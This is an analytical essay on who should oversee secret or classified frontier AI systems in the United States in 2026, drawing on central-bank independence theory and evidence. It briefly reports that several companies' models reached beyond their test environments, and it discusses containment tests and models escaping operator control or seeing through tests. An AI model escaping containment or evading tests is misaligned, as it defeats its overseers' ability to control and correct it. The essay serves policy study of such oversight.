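# Independent Expert Boards as Overseers of Classified Frontier AI Systems

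## Which AI systems are secret, and who oversees them now

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Developers release many of these systems to the public but run others only inside the company, and governments test and use some under secrecy laws. Outsiders cannot inspect a secret system, so somebody with access must do it for them. One candidate is an independent expert board, a public body of several specialists whom the law protects from political and commercial pressure, much as many countries protect their central bankers. The United States had no such board for AI in December 2026. Intelligence officials, a small testing centre in the Commerce Department and the companies themselves did the work instead.

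### Two kinds of secrecy

A *classified AI system* is a model that government secrecy rules keep from the public, or a model that anyone can buy but that is tested or used in secret. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon to provide AI services on classified systems, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy group that opposes the administration's approach. OpenAI sells its models openly, so the secrecy covers how the military uses them and how well they perform.

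A *company-confidential system* is a model that a developer runs internally and has not released. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was one until 26 June 2026. OpenAI said in its launch notice, quoted by the Center for American Progress, that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government beforehand. Officials therefore knew what the model could do before the public did, and keeping it confidential until the launch was OpenAI's business decision.

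Company-confidential and classified systems differ in who can end the secrecy. A company can publish whenever it likes, and a legislature can compel it to admit an inspector. Executive branch officials decide what classified information to release, and a person who leaks it risks prison. An overseer therefore needs a legal right of entry to inspect company-confidential systems, and for classified ones it also needs a way past the secrecy rules of the government it is overseeing.

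The same model can pass through both kinds of secrecy. Nguyen, who was the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic-intelligence agency, wrote in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that "the national security enterprise runs on AI infrastructure it does not own." A model might begin as a company's private project, go through a secret government test, and end up on a military network while the public buys a version of it. A board with authority over only one kind of secrecy could oversee the model for only part of that path.

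### Clearances, need to know and compartments

Classification is the formal marking of information as secret. In the United States, an authorised official judges how much disclosure would harm national security and assigns one of three levels: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

A *clearance* is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with classified material up to a given level. The government can suspend or withdraw a clearance. To see any particular material at that level, the holder must also have a *need to know*, which means that whoever controls the information agrees that the person needs it for a particular official task.

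Access to some classified material is restricted further through *compartmented programmes*. Officials keep a list of named people for each programme, brief them separately and exclude everyone else, including people with Top Secret clearances. Intelligence agencies use compartments to protect their sources and methods. The Pentagon runs similar "special access programmes" for certain weapons and operations, some of which it does not acknowledge.

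Under the ordinary secrecy rules, an overseer sees only what the agency under oversight agrees to show, unless a statute provides otherwise. Suppose a computer scientist on an oversight board has a Top Secret clearance and asks for a model's scores on a secret hacking test. The agency that ran the test can refuse on the grounds that she has no need to know. It can also put the scores in a compartment and leave her off the access list, and she may never learn that the compartment exists.

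### The June 2026 directives

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, combines a classified test with a voluntary scheme for access to new models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, roughly their skill at breaking into computer systems or defending them. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that designation after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

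A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before a planned early release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no review period before a public launch, and it disclaims any power to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

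According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the review could miss risky models if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. The report adds that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and relied on existing funds. The benchmark measures only cyber skill, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, or that evaded its operators' control, would not become "covered" on those grounds. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to report the results to Congress or the public.

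Three days later Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI. He rescinded the Biden administration's framework for AI in national security and told agencies to adopt frontier models "without delay", as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House also promised high-security computing facilities for future systems and a reserve of experts from outside government. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was leaving Americans exposed.

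NSPM-11 has some safeguards. The AI systems that agencies adopt must operate within the law and be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Officials must also write a governance policy for AI in national security systems, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal. The same summary lists a classified annex on the most sensitive matters, so the public will not be able to read all of the rules for secret AI or check whether agencies follow them.

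Together, the two directives give the NSA conflicting incentives. Its director decides which models deserve scrutiny, but the agency is also among the customers ordered to adopt the best models quickly. It has a good reason to test carefully, since a flawed model would hurt its own operations, but it also has a reason to keep quiet about a dangerous capability it would like to use.

### The unpublished framework

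The deadline for the voluntary scheme was 1 August. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration finished the framework early that month and declined to publish it. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release it. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the free-market right, to the Center for American Progress. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), they accepted that national security might justify withholding some portions, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could lead to *capture*, in which an overseer's decisions steadily shift towards the interests of those it oversees.

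The signatories' distinction is sound. There are good reasons to hide the questions in a hacking test, because an adversary could learn from them and a developer could train a model to pass. Those reasons do not justify hiding who decides, by what standard, or how a company can contest the result. Yet according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still did not know in mid-October which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

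Conner argues in his Center for American Progress analysis that the scheme is voluntary in name only. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two models by Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, out of public access. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said publicly that it did so at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. Conner infers that OpenAI complied because it feared similar treatment to Anthropic's. This is plausible, but he cites no statement from OpenAI to that effect. Whatever the motive, officials were influencing the timing of a major release about a month before they had finished the framework for doing so.

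### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September the administration turned to the companies' internal controls. By then, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had reached beyond the test environments they were supposed to stay in. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

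*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight in the two-page accord. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and after release. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess it again. An independent committee of the company's own directors should receive the reports and make sure staff fix the problems. None of this is legally required. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

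The commitments had no dates until 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The deadline for the directors' committee is softer, as the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

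The accord is modeled on financial auditing, where outside accountants report to a committee of directors. But accountants who audit listed companies work to legal standards, answer to a regulator and sign an opinion that shareholders can read. An AI auditor under the accord works for the company that hired it and, in Mascellino's description, reports no further than the company's directors. The auditors could still learn a good deal about company-confidential systems because they will work on site, but those without a clearance cannot examine how a model is used on a classified military network.

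The officials at the December meeting belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Trump also named Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump assigned them to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, and to protect Americans' interests. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the day after the announcement that he had not specified their powers.

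The task force is therefore responsible for both promotion and protection, and its chairman oversees intelligence agencies that use the technology. It can settle disputes between departments and bring company executives together, but it is poorly placed to reassure sceptics because all its members serve in the administration whose programmes would need checking.

### The state of the testing centre

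The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department, is the closest thing the United States has to a specialist civilian examiner. Until autumn 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. It also reported that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as its acting director.

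CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research. It is unclear exactly when, but in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped. Two former officials told the Associated Press that someone had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. This claim is less well supported than the rest, because the officials spoke anonymously, to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that politicians or the industry could get findings altered or toned down. Others expect that closeness to the president would make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

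Both could be right. A centre this small needs a patron, and its leaders will hesitate to embarrass a patron whose goodwill they depend on. The episode also shows that *formal independence*, which a legal text grants, can differ from *actual independence*, which shows in practice. The Associated Press calls CAISSI an independent division of its department. If the two former officials are right, its leaders now answer to a second authority, with no public change in its legal status.

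### What insulation means

An *insulated agency* is a public body whose leaders, money or decisions the law shields from day-to-day political control. Central banks are the familiar case: in many countries a finance minister may criticise an interest-rate decision but cannot reverse it or dismiss the people who made it. Insulation comes in degrees, and for an expert board on secret AI it would depend on seven features:

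- The mandate is the task that the law sets, and the standard by which others can judge whether the board has done it.
- Its powers determine whether the board can only report on a system, or can also recommend changes, withhold approval or order a halt.
- The terms of office fix how long members serve and on what grounds anyone may dismiss them.
- Placement is the board's position in the state: within a department, under the president, attached to the legislature or apart from all three. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on how far Congress may shield such officials from a president.
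- Access covers the models, test results, compartments, staff and money that the board can obtain without asking a favour of those it oversees.
- Publication rules settle what the board must tell the public, and who may delete passages first.
- An override is a legal procedure by which elected officials can set a decision of the board aside.

These features matter more for secret AI than for most regulated subjects, because the usual checks on a regulator are missing. The ABC News report draws a comparison with car safety, where researchers at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration run cars into walls, analyse what happens to the dummies and share the data. A manufacturer or journalist who doubts a rating can examine the figures, and years of road accidents will show whether the tests were predictive. Anyone can check a central bank in a similar way, by comparing the inflation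 rate with the target.

Outsiders cannot do the same with a classified benchmark. If an official announces that a model passed, the public cannot tell whether the test was demanding or lenient, or whether it took place at all. When CAISSI's reports stopped, the cause could have been a staff shortage, a policy change or findings that somebody wanted to hide, and outsiders could not tell which. Even a disaster is uncertain evidence, because officials may classify its details too.

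The public therefore has to judge the overseer by its design and its record, which can be seen without access to the secrets. The design includes who appoints the members, who can remove them, what they have a right to inspect and what happens when they object. The record includes whether the overseer has ever delivered unwelcome news to the government that created it, and whether its past statements held up once officials declassified the facts. A new board would have no record, so in its first years it would have to earn trust on its design alone.

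## Deciding whether an insulated board is the right tool

Many elected governments that could set interest rates themselves have handed the job to appointed officials. The standard explanation in economics is that a government free to choose the best policy at every moment can end up with worse results than one bound by its earlier promises. Whether an AI board deserves similar insulation depends on how far governments face the same problem with classified AI.

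### Why governments give up control of money

A plan is *time-inconsistent* when it is the best one to announce today but no longer the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built houses there, so the government announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. But once the houses are standing, protecting them is the sensible choice. Builders know this, so they build, and the army's engineers put up the levees. Patents pose the same problem. Once something has been invented, the public gains most if everyone may copy it freely, but if the government allowed this, there would soon be few new inventions.

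As Kydland and Prescott stressed, the government in these examples may weigh the whole future correctly at each step and still fail, because nothing makes its successors consider how expectations of their behaviour affect what people do now. A binding promise, such as a law against building on the flood plain, would solve this problem where wiser politicians would not.

In monetary policy, the temptation is to create surprise inflation. Firms and workers agree prices and wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, labour becomes cheaper relative to prices, so firms hire more people and output rises for a while. A government that wants more output therefore has a reason to promise low inflation and then create more than it promised. Barro and Gordon (1981) worked out what happens when the public expects this in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy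 in a Natural-Rate Model*.

A textbook version of the model, close to the one in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Time Inconsistency and the Inflation Bias* (2014), has two equations. The first describes the effect of a surprise on output:

y = yₙ + a(π − πᵉ)

Here y is output, yₙ is its normal level, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expect. The number a measures how much output rises for each point of surprise. The second equation is the loss that the policymaker tries to keep small:

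L = ½π² + ½λ(y − yₙ − k)²

Inflation and missing the output target both add to the loss. The target is k above normal output, perhaps because taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment lower than society would like. The weight λ measures how much the policymaker cares about output compared with inflation.

The policymaker takes expectations as given and chooses the inflation rate that minimises L. Setting the derivative to zero gives π = λa[k − a(π − πᵉ)]. People who understand this reasoning will expect exactly the inflation that the policymaker is going to choose. Then πᵉ equals π, the surprise disappears, and the result is:

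π = λak, with y = yₙ

Suppose that λ = 0.5, a = 1 and k = 4, with output and inflation in percentage points. If the public believes a promise of zero inflation, the policymaker does best by breaking it. Inflation of 1.33 raises output by 1.33 and cuts the loss from 4 to about 2.7. But people then expect 1.33, so the best response rises to about 1.8, and so on until both expected and actual inflation reach 2. At that point, slightly more inflation would add as much to the loss as the extra output would subtract. Output is back to normal and the loss is 6, compared with 4 under a binding promise of zero. Keeping the promise late would be even worse, because zero inflation when everyone expects 2 would push output 2 points below normal and raise the loss to 9.

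Concern for reputation can partly substitute for a binding promise. A policymaker who expects to stay in the job may resist the temptation to break a promise in order to keep the public's trust. In a later paper, Barro and Gordon found that this produces better results than unrestricted choice but worse results than an ideal, enforceable rule.

### The conservative central banker

Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules, but it is hard to write a rule that covers every shock to an economy. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposes instead that society appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, and let her set policy without interference. If her λ is 0.1 rather than 0.5, inflation in the example falls from 2 points to 0.4. The public believes she will keep inflation low because she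 wants low inflation herself.

The drawback is that a conservative banker does less to protect output from shocks. Suppose a jump in oil prices would by itself cut output by 3 points. A policymaker who shares society's preferences lets inflation rise from 2 to 3 percent, and output falls by 2 points. The conservative banker keeps inflation below 0.7 percent, and output falls by 2.7 points. For this reason, Rogoff found that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

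An AI board of unusually cautious experts would have the same weakness. If a hostile state began to attack hospitals with an AI system while the best defensive model was still awaiting approval, the board might hold the model back for too long. According to *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, a central bank with society's ordinary preferences and a suitably low inflation target does better than a conservative one, because it removes the excess inflation without making output less stable. The result is clearest when unemployment does not persist from one period to the next. This suggests putting caution into the board's instructions rather than choosing cautious members, but somebody must be able to write down a target.

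### What the record of central banks shows

To test the theory, economists first had to measure independence. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scores 16 provisions of central bank law on a scale from 0 to 1, for up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. The provisions cover the governor's appointment and dismissal, control over policy, the bank's objectives, and limits on its lending to the government. For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, and one of less than four years scores 0. The paper also counts how often governors left office and uses a questionnaire on actual practice sent to specialists in 23 countries.

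In industrial countries, greater legal independence of the central bank was associated with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence did not predict inflation, but frequent changes of central bank governor were associated with high inflation. Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua had some of the highest inflation rates in the sample, although their laws scored above the median for independence. Japan and Belgium had very low inflation, although their laws scored in the bottom quarter.

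They also found, less famously, that in industrial countries the limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole effect, while the rules on governors, policy-making and objectives added nothing significant. Countries that score well on one provision tend to score well on others, so the result is only weak evidence that the other provisions are useless. Still, it favours precise prohibitions when designing a new agency. The equivalent for AI might be a rule that no agency may run a model on a classified network until the board has received the model's test results.

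Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries and found that those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. They found little sign that political control affected growth or unemployment. *Central bank independence* (Walsh 2005), a survey of the field, reports that in the 1970s a move from the Bank of England's low independence to the German Bundesbank's high independence was associated with about four percentage points less inflation a year. Newer indices record when each legal reform took place, in one case for 154 countries from 1972 to 2017, so researchers can compare inflation before and after a reform. Earlier indices scored each bank only at fixed points in time.

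Countries that dislike inflation may be more willing to create independent central banks, so this evidence does not prove that independence causes low inflation. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that independence and low inflation both come from a financial sector that opposes inflation and is politically strong enough to defend a central bank that fights it. He built an index of that strength from four features, such as whether a country had a federal constitution and whether its commercial banks could also sell securities or insurance. Across 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1989, the index predicted both independence and low inflation. After he controlled for the index, independence had no significant effect on inflation.

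Posen's test has limits too. He had 68 observations, one for each country in each decade, and because strong financial opposition and independent banks usually appeared together, his statistics could not cleanly separate their effects. Federalism might also restrain inflation for reasons unrelated to bankers. But his doubt is common. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* also warns that such studies may have found the immediate reason for low inflation but missed the underlying one.

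If Posen is right, a statute will not protect an AI board for long unless some organised group wants the board to succeed. Bankers wanted stable prices, but AI developers and military agencies both gain from quick approvals. The most likely defenders are insurers, allied governments and developers who would accept a strict rule if it also bound their rivals. In the opinion article *AI has no future without credible regulation*, Mukunda (2026) urges the industry to take on this role. He argues that companies can plan around a rule they dislike, but not around rules that change every four years or at a president's whim.

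The wider political system also matters. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) grouped countries by how tightly their institutions constrained those in power, and examined inflation after each central bank reform. Inflation fell in the middle group. Reform had no visible effect in the most constrained countries, because politicians there had less scope for bad policy to begin with, and generally none in the least constrained, because rulers could ignore the new law. Zimbabwe, for example, gave its central bank more autonomy in 1995 and made controlling inflation its only monetary objective, but later suffered runaway inflation. The difference between the middle and least constrained groups was not statistically firm, and several countries reformed their central banks as part of a broader effort to reduce inflation.

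Secret AI in the United States is hard to place on this scale. Courts, elections and Congress constrain a president, but much less in classified programmes, where judges and voters see little. That may put secret AI in the middle range, where reform can help most. If officials could withhold whatever they liked from the board, Zimbabwe would be the better comparison.

Even successful reform can move a problem elsewhere, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the seesaw effect. Colombia made its central bank independent in 1991, and inflation fell while government spending rose. A few years later, President Ernesto Samper faced impeachment over drug money in his campaign. He could no longer buy support with cheap credit from the central bank, as a predecessor had in the 1970s, and several commentators believed that he used public-sector pay rises instead. Similarly, an agency that could not get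 an AI board's approval for a model might hire a contractor to run it, or call its use an experiment.

### Tucker's tests for delegation

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote *Unelected Power* (2018) about when a democracy may give authority to officials whom voters cannot remove. He restated parts of the argument in an essay for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that there is little reason to accept weaker democratic control unless insulating officials solves a problem of commitment.

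AI oversight does have such a problem. A government might promise never to use a model that fails a containment test, which checks whether the model stays inside the computer system assigned to it. Developers who believe the promise will spend money on passing. But a year later, the best available model might fail narrowly when a foreign rival is close to fielding something similar and several agencies, like the householders on the flood plain, have already built their operations around the model. The official who has to decide that week would have good reasons to grant a waiver. Developers can foresee this, so they spend less on containment in the first place. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists banking regulation among the other fields with this problem, and the parallel is close. Governments vow not to rescue reckless banks, then rescue them when a crisis comes.

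In the inflation model, a policymaker who gives in to the temptation to inflate gains no output in the end, so society loses nothing by a binding promise not to. But relaxing caution about AI could bring a real military advantage, so a board that refused to relax it would sometimes harm national security.

A race between states also differs from time inconsistency. Each government may want both sides to be careful but fear being the only one that is. A domestic board can bind its own government but not the rival, and the rival cannot see classified rulings that might reassure it. The commitment would mainly influence the developers whose models the board examines, because they would know whether it was kept.

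Tucker also requires a goal that outsiders can monitor. "Ostensibly committing to something vague or indeterminate is hardly commitment at all," he wrote in the Cato Institute essay. Secret AI meets this condition least well. AI safety has no equivalent of an inflation target, and ten years without a reported disaster might reflect good oversight, good luck or secrecy. Congress could set narrower goals, such as a completed test before each deployment, but a board could meet them and still miss a serious danger.

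According to Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, Tucker's criteria also include reasonably stable public preferences about a major social cost, and a reasonably stable policy for dealing with it. Almost everybody wants to avoid an AI catastrophe, but people disagree about how much risk to accept for a military lead, and whether the state should use AI for surveillance or in weapons. Policy is unsettled too, as the quick succession of directives and an accord in 2026 showed.

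Mukunda would answer that an insulated agency can create stability. That argument is reasonable for technical standards, which need not change with every president. It is less persuasive on questions of value, where an agency could keep policy stable only by overruling half the country. He also cites a Pew survey in which about 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Those respondents might welcome an expert board or distrust it as one more part of the government.

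Tucker argues that unelected officials who value the respect of their peers and the public will resist political pressure and stick to their mandate in order to earn it. Economists outside a central bank can study its decisions and praise or embarrass its governor, but few outsiders could read the work of a board overseeing classified AI. The people best placed to admire that work would hold security clearances, and many would work for the agencies and contractors the board supervises. Board members might then earn respect by accommodating those organizations. Publishing decisions after a delay would widen the audience, but the prospect of esteem ten years later is a weak incentive.

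Legislators must understand what they have delegated so that they can ask useful questions and answer to voters for the arrangement. Tucker doubts that they could explain the "equilibrium real interest rate" used in many monetary formulas, but expects they could explain why low inflation is good. Members of Congress could likewise explain a ban on models that help terrorists make a pathogen, but they would struggle to judge whether a particular benchmark measures a model's ability to do so.

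### Which tasks suit experts and which suit politicians

Alberto Alesina, who co-wrote the 1993 comparison, later developed a more general theory with Guido Tabellini. They asked in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2003) which tasks a society should assign to elected politicians, who want to win the next election, and which to appointed officials, who care about their professional standing. The table applies the theory's main conditions to secret AI, and the right-hand column gives the side that each condition favours.

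| Condition | How it applies to secret AI | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs technical ability more than effort | Few people can design a test that a capable model will not see through | Experts |
| Time inconsistency is a problem | Officials have reasons to waive a safety rule when a rival is close | Experts |
| Small, powerful groups have large stakes | A handful of developers and agencies gain from approval | Experts |
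| Public preferences may change, so flexibility is valuable | Both the technology and opinion about it are moving quickly | Politicians |
| The decision affects other policies | Deployment is part of defence, trade and diplomacy | Politicians |
| Someone must compensate the losers | A ban could cost one company a contract and hand it to a competitor | Politicians |

The conditions favour having different people assess a model and decide whether to use it. Finding out what a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold, is technical work whose results interested parties would like to influence, so an insulated board would be well suited to it. The same board would be badly suited to deciding whether to use the model anyway, because that decision involves foreign policy, money and public values.

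Alesina and Tabellini count powerful interests as a reason to keep politicians away from a decision, partly because politicians need campaign money. Appointed experts don't need campaign money, but they may hope for a job with a developer later. A board's advantage over politicians here therefore depends on how well its rules protect it from capture.

Politicians do not necessarily delegate the tasks that society would want them to. In another paper, Alesina and Tabellini argued that politicians keep policies that attract campaign contributions, such as trade, and delegate risky ones. Central banks are useful to them as scapegoats. A government might likewise create an AI board to have someone to blame after an accident. If it gave the board wide responsibility but little access to the systems, that would be a reason to suspect this motive.

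### The democratic objection

Voters could not dismiss the board the way they can dismiss a president who takes foolish risks with AI. Tucker himself conceded in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that courts cannot make up for this, because a legal check on power is no substitute for consent. Secrecy makes the objection stronger. People who dislike an interest-rate decision at least know about it and can campaign for a different law, but citizens might never learn that the board had stopped a weapon they would have wanted or approved one they would have opposed. The board's choices would also be as much moral as technical, and a computer science degree does not qualify anyone to decide how many accidental deaths a country should risk to stay ahead of a rival.

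Insulation may also lead to its own destruction. The Argument's *The price of expertise* reports the view of the political economists Gabriele Gratton and Jacob Edenhofer that expert institutions provoke a populist backlash when they put overall welfare before what the majority wants. Opponents can then complain that elites overrule the people and that elites are incompetent. The second complaint is bound to come up, since every expert body makes mistakes. A new AI board would be an easier target than the Federal Reserve, which is more than a century old and whose chairman, Jerome Powell, said that the Trump administration had threatened him with a criminal indictment over interest rates.

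Tucker's reply begins from the separation of powers. Parliaments fought for centuries to stop rulers from raising taxes without their consent. A president who controlled the printing of money could get around the legislature by paying the government's bills with new money and letting inflation shrink its debts. Tucker therefore concludes in the Cato Institute essay that "the last people who should hold the monetary power are the elected executive." On this view, an independent central bank protects the legislature, which writes the bank's mandate and can change or abolish it, because the president cannot quietly use the bank to avoid a vote.

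The argument carries over well to secret AI, because executive officials, rather than voters, now make these decisions. They make them in private, and some also want to use the models. If a board examined the systems and reported to Congress, elected representatives would learn things they do not know now, and voters would lose no choice they have today. Radix's critical review, *Democracy or Technocracy?*, judged Tucker's attempt to reconcile independence with democracy bold but inadequate. That doubt applies most strongly to a board with a veto. Experts who could forbid a president to use a system in wartime would be taking a decision away from an elected official, even if legislators could override them, as in Susanne Lohmann's model of central banks.

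Congress and an expert board could divide authority the way governments and central banks do. Walsh distinguishes *goal independence*, the freedom to decide what policy should achieve, from *instrument independence*, the freedom to decide how to achieve it. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. For AI, Congress could prohibit agencies in advance from deploying any model that can escape its operators' control, and the board could determine whether a given model can. The experts would then settle a question of fact under a rule made by elected officials. If Congress could not agree on a rule, the board could still report its findings, but it would have no good claim to make the choice itself.

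## Writing a mandate the board can be held to

If elected officials set the goal and experts establish the facts, somebody has to write the goal down. A vague mandate gives board members no guidance when their duties conflict, and gives outsiders no way to prove that the board has failed. In 1976 Senator Hubert Humphrey, who wanted more explicit goals, complained that officials had "conveniently ignored" the Employment Act of 1946, a broad federal commitment to high employment (Richmond Fed, 2011).

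### Three forms of central bank mandate

The British government sets an inflation target for the Bank of England, but the figure is not in the statute. *Role of the Bank* (1998), the part of the law on monetary policy, requires the Bank to "maintain price stability" and, "subject to that, ... support the economic policy of Her Majesty's Government". The *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the Treasury to define price stability at least once a year, publish the definition and lay it before Parliament. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the target as a 2% annual rise in consumer prices, according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC with CPI at 3.1%* (2026).

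If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Governor must write the Chancellor an open letter. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters* lists what it should contain, including why inflation missed the target, what the Bank is doing about it, how long the return to target should take and how much lost output the Bank is accepting in the meantime. Inflation of 3.1% in August 2026 led to such a letter in September. The Governor has to explain a miss but doesn't lose the job over it, which is sensible because an oil shock can cause a miss that no central banker could have prevented.

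Parliament can also use the number to judge the Bank's performance. The Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026), which announced an inquiry, reported that inflation had averaged 2.5% since independence in 1997, compared with 7.3% over the previous 30 years, and had been above target for most of the last five years.

*Article 127* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union ranks the objectives of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks. Price stability is the "primary objective", and they must also support the Union's general economic policies, but only "without prejudice to the objective of price stability". The ECB's members therefore know which goal takes priority in a conflict. The treaty doesn't define price stability with a number, however, so the ECB has partly set the standard by which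 others judge it. Since July 2021 it has aimed for 2% inflation over the medium term, according to Banque de France's *History and economics of the primary objective of price stability*. The legal scholar Siekmann argues that the ECB has misread the treaty, and that price stability means inflation close to zero.

*The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (Salib and Ghazaleh, 2025) shows that British ministers deliberately borrowed the ranking of objectives from Europe, although Gordon Brown, then Chancellor, had first wanted objectives "exactly the same as the Fed". The main difference between the British and European mandates is who sets the inflation target.

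Since 1977 the Federal Reserve has been required by statute to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates", with no ranking among these goals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026) explains that the Fed itself chose to define stable prices as 2% inflation, and that it refuses to set a figure for employment because maximum employment "is not directly measurable". If Congress asks why the Fed missed one goal, the Fed can answer that it was pursuing another, an excuse that a central bank with a single goal would not have.

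That may have happened in 2021. Inflation began to climb in April, when unemployment was 6.1%, but the Fed did not raise interest rates until March 2022, when inflation was around 7%. The Congressional Research Service attributes most of the delay to a mistaken forecast that the surge would pass. It acknowledges that concern for jobs may have played a part early on, and nobody can now tell how much each contributed.

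The Federal Reserve's unranked goals do not seem to have produced worse results than the European Central Bank's ranked ones. From 2000 to 2020 inflation averaged 2.1% in the United States and 1.7% in the eurozone, and from 2021 to 2025 it averaged 4.5% and 4.2%. Two economies are thin evidence, but they suggest that the form of a mandate matters more for judging a central bank than for guiding its decisions, and judging is the harder problem for an AI board.

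### Who chooses the goal, and who chooses the means

*How independent should a central bank be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) introduced the distinction between goal and instrument independence. New Zealand's central bank had a contract with the government that fixed its goals precisely, but the bank chose its own methods, so it had only instrument independence. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither.

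Debelle and Fischer wanted politicians to keep the choice of goal because fighting inflation reduces output, and a central bank isolated from politics might accept too large a loss. Germany's Bundesbank was the most admired independent bank of the time, yet they calculated that Germany lost output worth about 3.6% of GDP for each point by which inflation fell between 1981 and 1986. The United States lost about 1.8% per point in its disinflation of 1980 to 1984. An AI board free to choose its own goal might likewise accept a large loss in defence for a small gain in safety, or the reverse, and voters would have had no say in the trade-off.

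The NSA director has much of both freedoms, because the director helps set Executive Order 14409's classified threshold and then applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert is in a position to catch errors. Congress could not hold the director to a goal that most of its members cannot see.

Legislators also have a practical reason to set goals without prescribing methods. The Fed's statute, in *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives*, also requires it to keep the growth of money and credit in line with the economy's potential. Many central banks once set policy by such measures, until the link between money and inflation became unreliable. Debelle's *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* quotes Gerald Bouey, a Canadian central bank governor, as saying, "We didn't abandon monetary targets, they abandoned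 us". If a statute named today's AI benchmarks, they would become unreliable much sooner.

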